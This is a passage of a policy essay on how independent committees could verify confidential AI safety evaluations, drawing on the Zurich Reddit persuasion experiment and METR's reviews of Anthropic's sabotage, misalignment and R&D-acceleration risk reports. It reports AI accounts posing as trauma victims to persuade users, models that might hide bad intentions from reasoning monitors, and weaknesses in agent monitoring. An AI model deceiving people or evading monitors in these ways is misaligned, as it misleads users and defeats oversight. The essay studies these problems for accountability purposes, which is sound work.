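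The summary also says that the university's ethics committee approved the study. But in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, a university spokesperson says the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging". The committee gave the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The researchers broke the forum's ban on AI comments and told users nothing until the experiment was over. They also told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

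Nobody was clearly responsible for making the researchers follow the advice. The university told Swissinfo for *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* that the ethics committee saw the plan in April 2024, but that the lead researcher left the university that September and started the experiment afterwards. The university therefore held the researchers responsible, although it also gave the lead researcher a formal warning.

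The forum's moderators asked the university to block publication. It declined, saying the risks were minimal and the findings important. After a public outcry and legal threats from Reddit, the researchers apologised and decided not to publish. But the users still hadn't consented, and the claim that AI was up to six times as persuasive as people was already circulating without the data needed to check it.

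A verification committee should check whether participants consented before it looks at the results. It should read the ethics committee's opinion, since a study described as "approved" can still have ignored a list of recommendations, and compare the plan the ethics committee saw with the study that took place. If a verification committee certified the persuasion rate and mentioned the missing consent in a footnote, a developer could skip consent and still get credit for the result.

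### What a committee would have to check

Regrading is less useful here than in a weapons test because the main outcome is a number that a participant chose on a scale, which the committee can't mark again. Rerunning the test is expensive. A rerun would need about 160 people in each group, all opposed at the start, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one on public policy (31% against 46%). Fewer than half of DeepMind's participants were opposed at the start, so the committee would have to recruit around 700 people.

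**Consent and debriefing.** A persuasion study can be honest with participants without spoiling the result. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the consent form warned that some information might be inaccurate, and participants knew they were talking to an AI. Everyone who heard arguments for a conspiracy went through a structured correction before leaving. DeepMind's participants had more false information to unlearn, because the researchers had invented the charities, investment funds and supplements. They got a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. The committee should ask how many people dropped out before being debriefed, since they may have left with an uncorrected false belief. It should also check that participants agreed to let outsiders read their conversations.

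DeepMind's participants in the US could give up some of a $3 bonus, which is little evidence of what a model could do with someone's savings. Ethics limits how far researchers can raise the stakes, so a null result at $3 should carry little weight. Where humans are the comparison, the committee should also check their pay and preparation. What "no more persuasive than a person" means depends on whether that person is a bored survey worker or a champion debater with a chance at a £1,000 prize.

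DeepMind stopped participants from leaving the browser window so they couldn't look up the invented charities. Some may still have guessed the study's purpose, and a person who doubts that a charity exists has a good reason not to donate. Researchers should ask participants what they thought the study was about before revealing its purpose, and report the results with and without those who guessed.

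A developer that wanted a reassuring result could give the comparison group very persuasive flip cards. DeepMind doesn't appear to have done this on purpose, but its health cards, which it presented as focus-group reviews, changed more minds than its cards on other subjects. That may partly explain why the model looked weak on health. The model's safeguards may also have held it back there, which is a familiar problem in eliciting a model's full ability.

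A developer could make the same model look alarming or harmless by choosing when to measure its effect. Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants to rate the political positions again five to ten months later, and 2,782 did. Among these people, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The right time to measure depends on the danger. An election campaign needs the change to last until people vote, but a fraudster needs the victim to agree only once, as Yudkowsky needed his opponents to do in his AI-box experiments.

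A test of manipulation has to distinguish it from rational persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues define rational persuasion as offering facts and reasons that a person can examine, and manipulation as bypassing the person's ability to reason. They look for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, social pressure, false promises, false urgency, making the person doubt their surroundings, and making them doubt their own perception. An AI grader agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples, but with human raters on only 57% of difficult ones. Its agreement with experts on difficult examples was also low, at 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The committee should have several people label the same conversations and publish how often they disagreed.

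The list of tactics omits plain factual falsehoods, although the definition of manipulation includes misrepresenting information. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. A model could therefore persuade people with many calm, confident errors and still score well on a test that looks for appeals to fear and guilt. The committee would need to check facts as well as tactics.

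### What to publish instead

A developer can publish most of what an outsider needs without releasing the transcripts: each participant's ratings before and after, the group they were in, whether they finished, and how many true and false claims they heard. Personal details can be removed or made less precise. Publishing this data helps people find mistakes. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports a mismatch between the criteria the paper described and those in its published analysis. The researchers sent the journal their raw data and updated results, and they say the updated results are similar in size to the originals.

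Developers can also publish the test itself. Google DeepMind (2026) released all the materials needed to run its studies with new participants, and its researchers aim to release data too. Anyone with enough money can then try to replicate a result on a public model, but not on an unreleased model or one without its safeguards. A committee would be most useful for those models.

Labels for the tactics used in each conversation are a reasonable substitute for the text if they come with the outcomes. After the Zurich experiment, Reddit let the moderators release the AI's comments, and *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used another AI model to classify all 1,532 of them. The AI claimed an identity or personal experience in 43%, cited outside sources in 75% and disagreed with or corrected the user in 93%. But the archive doesn't show which model or experimental condition produced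 each comment, so nobody can use it to work out whether personalisation helped. A developer could avoid this problem by publishing a table of how often each tactic appeared in conversations that did and didn't change someone's mind.

Reusable scripts are probably less of a worry than they first seem. Hackenburg and colleagues published example conversations, and anyone can download the Zurich comments. Someone with access to a persuasive model has little need for an old transcript, because they can generate new arguments for each target. Secrecy makes more sense for a test aimed at a particular kind of victim, such as bank staff or the employees who guard an AI system, because the same approach might work on other people in the same role.

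For ordinary political persuasion, privacy is the better reason to hold back the text. Ethics approval doesn't resolve the privacy concern. Researchers in Liverpool retracted a paper based on Reddit posts after the community they had studied complained, even though they said they had ethical approval, according to Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?*. A developer should ask for permission to quote after the debriefing, when participants know the test's purpose.

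Participants could also describe the conversation in their own words and decide whether to publish their accounts. Even the AI-box rules allow the players to say more if both consent. These accounts would show what the experience was like, but people are poor judges of what happened to them. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up.

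## What happened when outsiders reviewed AI evidence they could not publish?

No working verification committee is known, but METR has done similar work on its own. Since the summer of 2025, it has repeatedly read confidential material from AI developers, mostly Anthropic, and published its opinion of that material.

Most of these reviews dealt with a risk report, a developer's written argument about how dangerous its models are. Anthropic writes a full private version and publishes a redacted one. Because a risk report draws on many tests, staff surveys and assumptions about how the company works, METR mostly judged whether the evidence supported the conclusion. It didn't recount successes and failures the way a committee would for the invented developer's 2,000 runs.

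### A trial run in 2025

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 committing serious sabotage, which would involve a model acting on its own in ways that help cause a later catastrophe, for example by spoiling safety research or hiding weaknesses in code. The report was practice for reports that Anthropic's safety policy might later require. Anthropic released it with two reviews, one by its own employees and one by METR.

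METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) includes an appendix on how the reviewers worked. A small team received a draft of the risk report on 20 August, about ten weeks before publication. The team read the full text, the version Anthropic planned to publish, a review by Anthropic employees, and sample data from Anthropic's tests of how the models behave. It also saw the internal evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below one of the company's thresholds.

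METR then asked Anthropic to fill in an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions the review would depend on. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly weaken a dangerous ability. Another was that METR knew of every tool or technique needed to get the model's best performance.

Anthropic first answered the checklist by saying that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, and people who monitor its reasoning will then find nothing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer may well have been an honest error, but a reviewer who accepted it without asking for details would have repeated it to the public.

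METR also wanted to know whether employees' answers would match Anthropic's. Anthropic asked for volunteers who knew the subject, and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies. This is weak evidence, because if a fifth of the relevant staff knew something that contradicted the checklist, an interview with one of them chosen at random would miss it 80% of the time.

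Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a mutual non-disclosure agreement. METR understood that this was to prevent leaks, and reports that Anthropic changed nothing. But both METR's review and Anthropic's risk report went through several drafts. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, largely because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. The fixes improved the risk report, but readers see fewer problems than METR first found. A committee could avoid this by publishing every issue it raised and the developer's response, much as OpenAI did with the recommendations on its gpt-oss tests.

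METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals almost instinctively, without writing any reasoning that would reveal them. METR thought this unlikely in a model with such limited capabilities.

Anthropic had also asked METR to judge the redactions. METR found them small, clearly marked and reasonable, and said that only those covering technical differences between successive models mattered to its assessment. At METR's suggestion, the public report mentions that Anthropic had shared an estimate of how far it had scaled up training, but omits the number. METR couldn't verify that estimate. The checklist questions are public, but METR wasn't allowed to publish Anthropic's answers.

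### A conclusion the evidence didn't support

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed this argument using confidential material and concluded that the report did not adequately support it.

Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how employees used the model. METR said the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was poor. Its earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

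METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report of Opus 4.6 automating a whole field. A verification committee that reported on each claim separately could make the same distinction. Other tests might convince it that the invented developer's model is harmless, even if it found that the 2,000 failures prove very little.

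METR published two versions of this review. The original covered the report as METR first received it, and the other accounted for the corrections Anthropic was planning. METR told readers to rely on the original. This solved the problem with the pilot, because anyone could see what had been wrong before Anthropic fixed it.

According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's report had no specific redactions for METR to assess. But the report relied heavily on private evidence, including internal tests and the staff survey, which Anthropic only summarised. METR didn't examine whether Anthropic was right to leave the rest out. A developer can therefore withhold a lot without redacting any text, and a redaction statement that covers only deleted passages would not include this withheld evidence. In March, METR (2026) also reviewed a separate sabotage report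 on Opus 4.6, again using both public and confidential evidence.

### Four companies at once

In May 2026, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered a wider exercise involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside the companies could start operating without permission. Each company gave the reviewers access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and shared private information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast it was improving.

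METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and could ask METR to remove a fact or conceal which company it came from. METR wrote the public report from what was left. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made small corrections and additions in response to their comments, but they had no right to approve the report as a whole. This was an improvement on some earlier evaluations, for which METR had needed that approval.

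A company could also leave without the public finding out, as long as it had not yet approved the release of its information. METR offered this option partly to protect its working relationships with the companies. Suppose six companies had joined and two had left after reading unfavourable private reports. The published report would cover the four with the least to hide but would look like a fair picture of the industry. There is no sign that this happened, but readers cannot rule it out. METR could remove the doubt next time by naming the participants on the first day.

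METR admits that its need for good relations also affected smaller decisions. It objected to a redaction only when it had a fairly strong reason, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was hard to defend and had little bearing on its main findings. Those can be sound editorial reasons, but METR does not mention leaving out flattering claims on the same grounds. If it applied this standard only to unflattering claims, the report will make the companies look slightly better than the evidence warrants.

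The report has a redaction statement, a public note on whether a company removed material and whether the conclusions depended on it. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. METR itself decided what was important, and it acknowledges that companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text. The statement could easily be more informative. A sentence such as "Company A removed 14 passages, none of which affected our conclusions" would show readers how heavily each company had edited without revealing any secrets.

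METR stands by its conclusions but accepts that the pilot was not designed to hold companies firmly to account. A reader commenting on the summary argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation, which is hard to dispute while reviews are voluntary. But the public knows about these compromises only because METR described them. A less candid evaluator could have made the same compromises and looked more independent by not disclosing them.

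### A veto that Anthropic didn't use

Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the report's claim that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer didn't intend. The three METR researchers describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on the private version of the risk report.

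Anthropic had the right to veto the review or delete any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from the company, but changed none of their conclusions.

On these terms, METR published what is probably its harshest review. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

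The private report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The case is similar to that of AstraZeneca's vaccine, except that METR could publish its objection, though only because Anthropic let it.

Readers know which way the public report misled them, but not by how much. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, because describing what a monitor missed could help someone evade it. The reviewers could have said how serious the problem was without describing it, for instance by stating whether Anthropic's argument would hold even if the monitoring didn't work at all.

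This case doesn't show that a veto is harmless, because people can read only the reviews that nobody vetoed. If Anthropic had used its veto, there would have been no public review or redaction statement, and the public might never have known that anyone had looked at the evidence.

Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to these terms before Anthropic announced a new arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October. The company said it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It explained that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, so evaluators would read the confidential material and share their evidence and conclusions. Here a developer is making more or less the same argument as the one for a verification committee.

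### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's largest review of a single company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November. It examines whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speed-up was due to AI. If AI helps to build better AI, which then helps even more, progress could become too fast for people to control.

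The review lasted from 12 August to 29 October, whereas outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the review took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews. That is roughly half a year's work for one person.

METR saw test scores for Anthropic's released and unreleased models, along with internal data on training, computing power, staffing and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access was better than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor got access to the unreleased models themselves, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists this as one of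 the main limitations.

Midway through METR's review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR hadn't reached any conclusion on the question, so Anthropic wasn't suppressing a finding, and METR told readers about the change. But the public still doesn't know the split. In a clinical trial, dropping a planned analysis partway through is a warning sign. A committee should publish its list of planned checks at the start so that nobody can drop one quietly.

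To measure progress, METR used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Anthropic calculates its own version, called AECI. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score, not for METR's choices about the analysis, which mattered a good deal.

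| Calculation | Rate of improvement compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using confidential evidence too | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to standard tests than those of other companies, which would hide some of that progress.

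The published numbers are therefore consistent with a large acceleration or almost none. METR settled on a figure of about two partly because of other evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of how much Anthropic's algorithms had improved, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing that information. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

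The hidden evidence does not settle the question. METR explains that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it. The METR team was not unanimous about the doubling, and a reader with full access might well have concluded that the figure was closer to 1.4.

Anthropic let METR publish some valuable information. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue there was a single jump, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and no lasting change in speed. The scores of unreleased models make that much harder to argue. Adding the latest of these scores also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

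Readers have less evidence about what caused the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) didn't explain it. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up by October, and that other factors played a larger part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

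In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't on the review team and hadn't seen the unredacted report, had to take the reviewers' word on this point.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is a better reason than most commercial ones, because if the acceleration is dangerous, so are instructions for reproducing it. But like other commercial reasons, it will probably stop applying over time, so Anthropic could agree now to publish the redacted passages on a fixed date.

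### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The same investigation let METR compare the two versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version, *Risk Report* (2026), stated that AI had sped up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported at the time that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered improvements in the models.

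The private version was less reassuring. Brinsa describes a central estimate of acceleration just below a factor of two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". When METR did the arithmetic on the private version's own numbers, one of the main indicators came out at a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

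The public sentence, "not yet by a factor of 2", is technically true of 1.97, so a checker who asked only whether it was true would have approved it. But a reader might imagine 1.3 or 1.5, and would hardly imagine 1.97. Merck's paper on Vioxx misled in a similar way when it reversed the comparison for heart attacks. Secrecy is a poor excuse in Anthropic's case, because it is hard to see how a competitor would learn more from "about two" than from "less than two".

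The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. By Cotra's summary, the company crosses it when its progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the larger assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026), quotes METR's view that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

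The 1.97 comes from one indicator in the August report, and METR's 1.9 comes from test scores up to October, so the 1.9 shouldn't be taken as confirmation of the 1.97. The public sentence was about a third measure, how much faster research was going than it would have gone without AI.

Neither number proves that Anthropic crossed the threshold. The policy compares progress with the fastest sustained rate of the past, whereas METR compared it with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic was unusually slow for part of that period, METR's ratio is too high for this purpose. How much of the increase AI caused also matters. If progress doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, on the simplest reading AI alone would have raised the rate by a factor of 1.8. Cotra still thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its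 planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

A committee could establish what the private report contained and whether the public sentence summarized it fairly. It couldn't decide whether an uncertain 1.97 counts as two, because that depends on how the developer worded its threshold, but it could have raised the problem before publication. The public waited about twelve weeks for METR's correction. At the pace METR estimated, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it previously made in more than five months.

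### How willing was METR to disagree?

METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence, reasoning and presentation of a number. It has also criticised OpenAI. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks inside the company and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but METR hasn't verified this.

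METR has not yet told the public that a developer was wrong about the overall level of risk. In the pilot review, the February review and both reviews of the August report, it criticised the developer's argument but agreed that catastrophic risk was low. The simplest explanation is that the risk was low because the models weren't capable enough. But a reviewer who was willing to criticise details and reluctant to dispute the main conclusion would have left the same record. Readers can't tell which explanation is right until METR reviews a developer's conclusion that turns out to be false.

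The November assessment looks like the best test so far, because METR contradicted the impression left by a public report. But it isn't clear how unwelcome the finding was to Anthropic. Its chief executive was calling for slower progress, which made the acceleration embarrassing, but the company was also preparing to sell shares, and investors may like to hear that it is improving its models twice as fast. METR probably took a greater risk by criticizing the redactions, and it acknowledged that such criticism could affect its future access to companies. METR accepts no payment for this work but depends on developers for access and free use of their models.

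A developer's legal rights don't reliably predict how much the public gets to see. Anthropic had the right to block the October review entirely but removed nothing from it. In November it let METR state its main conclusions freely but removed most of the best evidence, probably because this review described how Anthropic's research was going, while the October review commented on an argument. A committee that negotiates only for the right to publish could therefore end up publishing a conclusion with very little evidence to support it. Before starting, it should also agree with the developer on specific facts it can disclose, such as the number of runs or the size of an effect.

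All of this evidence comes from one organisation, METR, and mostly from its work with one developer, Anthropic, which had invited it in. Anthropic may tolerate criticism better than its competitors do, and a developer with something serious to hide is less likely to invite anyone. METR also isn't a standing committee. It negotiated different terms for each project, and nothing obliged it to review the next risk report or a developer to provide one.

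METR's reviews showed that outsiders can read confidential evidence, find weaknesses in an argument and publish their disagreement. The invented case requires a different skill, because reviewers must regrade a developer's secret transcripts from a weapons test, and METR did not do that. It perhaps came closest in the February report, when it noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no".

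## What should the charter say?

METR negotiated separate terms for each of its reviews, so what the public learned depended partly on what a company would accept at the time. A verification committee should agree on its terms with the company before anyone knows the result, as a trial committee does in its charter, and should publish those terms. Otherwise the committee and the company will be arguing about how to announce a bad result after they have seen it.

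### Two texts to start from

When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October 2026, the company could still veto the whole review. METR had just written new principles for working with AI companies and applied them in the review it published on 5 November. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could tell readers that Anthropic had removed something and whether any finding depended significantly on it.

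Press accounts of METR's new position inside Anthropic together suggest that a company may be unable to stop a report but still able to cut parts of it. The Japanese report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) says that Anthropic has no veto over publication. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) says that Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

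The other model is the Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee, which METR appointed when it was still called ARC Evals. The committee advised on the organisation's most dangerous activities. It couldn't bind ARC Evals but could criticise it in public.

It isn't clear what became of this committee. ARC Evals left its parent organisation and became METR in December 2023. METR's *Updates*, a list of announcements going back to June 2023, has no entry about the committee's work or its end, and METR doesn't mention it on its About page of November 2026. Perhaps it lapsed when the organisation became independent. An outsider can't tell whether its members approved of everything, objected in private or never met. A charter can prevent this with one sentence (the indented sentences here and below are suggested wording, not quotations):

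> The developer and the committee each announce within ten business days if the committee closes, loses a member or stops receiving records.

Some members will leave for private reasons, so the announcement needn't explain why.

### The question and the evidence

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify or falsify. She is writing mainly about the risk of losing control of AI, which nobody has a settled way to measure. A count of failures on a fixed test is much easier to check, but a developer's conclusion that its model is safe is also hard to verify or falsify cleanly.

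A developer will probably want the committee to check only the count. That keeps the members away from matters of opinion, and they can finish on time. But the developer could then put "independently verified" above a safety conclusion that nobody had examined. A very broad question has the opposite fault, because the committee could spend months on it and end with an impression. Separate answers to a few fixed questions seem best:

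> The committee reports separately whether the records are complete, whether all 2,000 answers were failures, whether the elicitation met the registered standard, and whether the result supports the developer's safety conclusion.

Anthropic has gone furthest on access. It gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, and according to 春夏冬 they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. This suits a long investigation of a whole company. A committee that is checking one test needs less, and members who spend months in the developer's offices may start to think like colleagues. But if the developer draws up a list of files, it can leave out the one that shows the discarded runs. It may also have good reasons to refuse a request, such as a contract with another company. The charter can allow refusals as long as the public hears about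 them:

> The committee may see any record of the registered test and privately interview anyone who worked on it. It publishes a list of the requests the developer refused.

The committee should deliberate in closed sessions so that the developer, even if it already has the results, doesn't learn what the members suspect before they finish their review. The developer's engineers should attend an open session first, because they can quickly explain problems such as why a tool failed during testing, and then leave before deliberations begin. A Merck employee stayed for the private deliberations on VIGOR and wrote the minutes, and nobody can now show that her presence didn't affect them.

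Computer logs can undermine the confidentiality of a closed session. If members read transcripts on the developer's premises, the developer's access log shows which files they opened twice. The developer needs that log to detect theft, but its evaluation team doesn't need to see it.

> The developer's staff attend only the open session, and nobody who worked on the test may see which transcripts the members opened until the committee publishes its finding.

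### What the committee may publish

METR's newer terms let a company remove "any non-public information". That covers almost everything, because whatever a committee learns is non-public until the committee publishes it.

The argument for giving the developer this power is that it knows best which details a competitor could use, and may be unable to explain the danger without revealing them. On 4 December 2026, White refused on Anthropic's behalf to give a committee of the British Parliament the unredacted version of METR's November assessment (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White repeated the company's commercial reasons, but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work.

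A developer with the final say over redactions could use it to hide embarrassing details, since it knows best which those are. A committee with the final say would not have this conflict of interest, but its members might misjudge a trade secret or a hazard, and nobody can take back a published protocol. The charter should therefore limit the grounds for redaction and name a referee in advance, ideally someone who understands the hazard and works for neither side. The referee should decide within five business days, and the disputed passage stays out until then.

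> The developer may remove a passage only if it would identify a participant, reveal a trade secret, spoil a test still in use or help someone cause severe harm. It may never remove a verdict, a dissent or a correction to a number the developer has published.

Without the rule on corrections, a developer could treat the number of successes as safe to publish while it was zero, then call it secret once it was higher. A developer that thinks publishing the number would be hazardous can leave it out of its own announcement, but must decide whether to do so before it knows what the committee will find.

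The redaction statement describes what kind of material is missing. A committee could add to METR's version how many passages the developer removed, on what grounds, and whether the missing material would make a reader more or less worried. Disclosing that last point will occasionally reveal the secret, as a developer may object, but a competitor can't do much with the knowledge that a hidden passage is bad news.

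> In every finding, including those with no redactions, the committee states how many passages the developer removed, on what grounds, whether any conclusion depended on them, and whether they would make a reader more or less worried.

An AI committee can publish how its members voted because, unlike a trial committee, it has no unfinished experiment to protect. It still has to decide whether to name the dissenters. Naming them makes them accountable, but they may lose work because the industry is small. If they stay anonymous, they can exaggerate without consequences. Members can probably decide this for themselves.

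> Any member may publish a dissent of up to 300 words with the finding, signed or unsigned.

Deadlines mostly protect the committee from delay by the developer. If the clock starts only when the developer has handed over every file, the developer can postpone the finding by holding one back. With a fixed date, members may have to publish before they have finished, but they can say what they haven't checked. The charter should set the deadline to suit the test. Thirty business days would be enough for 2,000 short answers, but transcripts of an AI agent working for hours would need longer.

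> The committee publishes its finding 30 business days after the developer submits the final hash of its log, and marks as unverified anything the developer has not supplied.

The developer should see a draft before publication so that it can point out mistakes and mark redactions. A week's notice, which METR gave companies in May 2026, seems reasonable. If the developer fixes its own errors after reading the draft, the committee can publish both versions of its finding and an appendix on the differences, as METR (2026) did when it reviewed the February risk report.

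### Corrections and warnings

A developer can also mislead people after the committee has finished, by quoting only part of the finding. Publishing the full text won't prevent this, because few people will read it, and a partial account can spread quickly. AstraZeneca's efficacy figure spread worldwide within a day. The committee doesn't have time to police every interview with the chief executive, so a reasonable limit is to cover only statements about the reviewed test, for a year or so.

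The charter should require the committee to judge what a statement would lead a reader to believe. Anthropic's statement "not yet by a factor of 2" was true of an estimate of 1.97, so a rule against false statements would not have covered it.

> If the developer describes the test in a way that would mislead someone who has not seen the records, the committee asks for a correction. If the developer has not made one after two business days, the committee publishes its own.

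The committee can't wait for any of these procedures when it finds an urgent danger. Suppose that partway through the review, a member reads a transcript in which a model that millions of people already use correctly explains how to make a weapon. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* argues that when a company learns its model can explain new ways to make biological weapons, biosecurity experts and government officials must hear about it immediately. The same reasoning applies when a committee learns it first.

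The charter should say how many members must agree before the committee alerts officials. If it takes a majority, members may spend a week debating while the model stays online. If one member is enough, officials may get a series of false alarms and stop listening, and every extra person who sees a hazardous transcript could leak it. Two members seems a fair compromise. The charter should also name the official to contact and a secure way to send the material, because members who have to find the right person in a hurry may send the transcript by ordinary email.

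> If any two members believe a record reveals an urgent danger, they tell the developer and the named official the same day, and no duty of confidentiality prevents this.

### How the committee keeps its own secrets

A committee that demands a developer's most dangerous files has to show that it can protect them. METR has published a good deal about how it does this. In February 2026, it described a confidentiality policy with six levels, from public to siloed inside the organisation. Staff put the level at the start of document and chat channel names so that nobody has to remember it. When a developer gives METR an unreleased model, only the researchers evaluating the model can see its outputs. They refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is.

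Five people reading one set of transcripts could manage with three confidentiality levels instead of six: what the committee has published, what members may discuss with the developer, and what must stay in the reading room.

The charter can adopt METR's advice on conversation almost unchanged. In its policy, METR warns staff about calendar entries that appear on the screen outside a meeting room, and about betting on prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. It also warns them against confirming that they *don't* have access to something, because people can then work out by elimination what they do have access to. A committee member who tells a journalist "we found nothing" about one developer and "no comment" about another has implied that the committee found something about the second. New METR staff practise with mock questioning, and committee members should too.

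METR also tells staff not to use non-public information when commenting on developers, though it allows some broader comparisons in official communication. This fits the correction clause, because individual members stay silent and the committee comments in writing.

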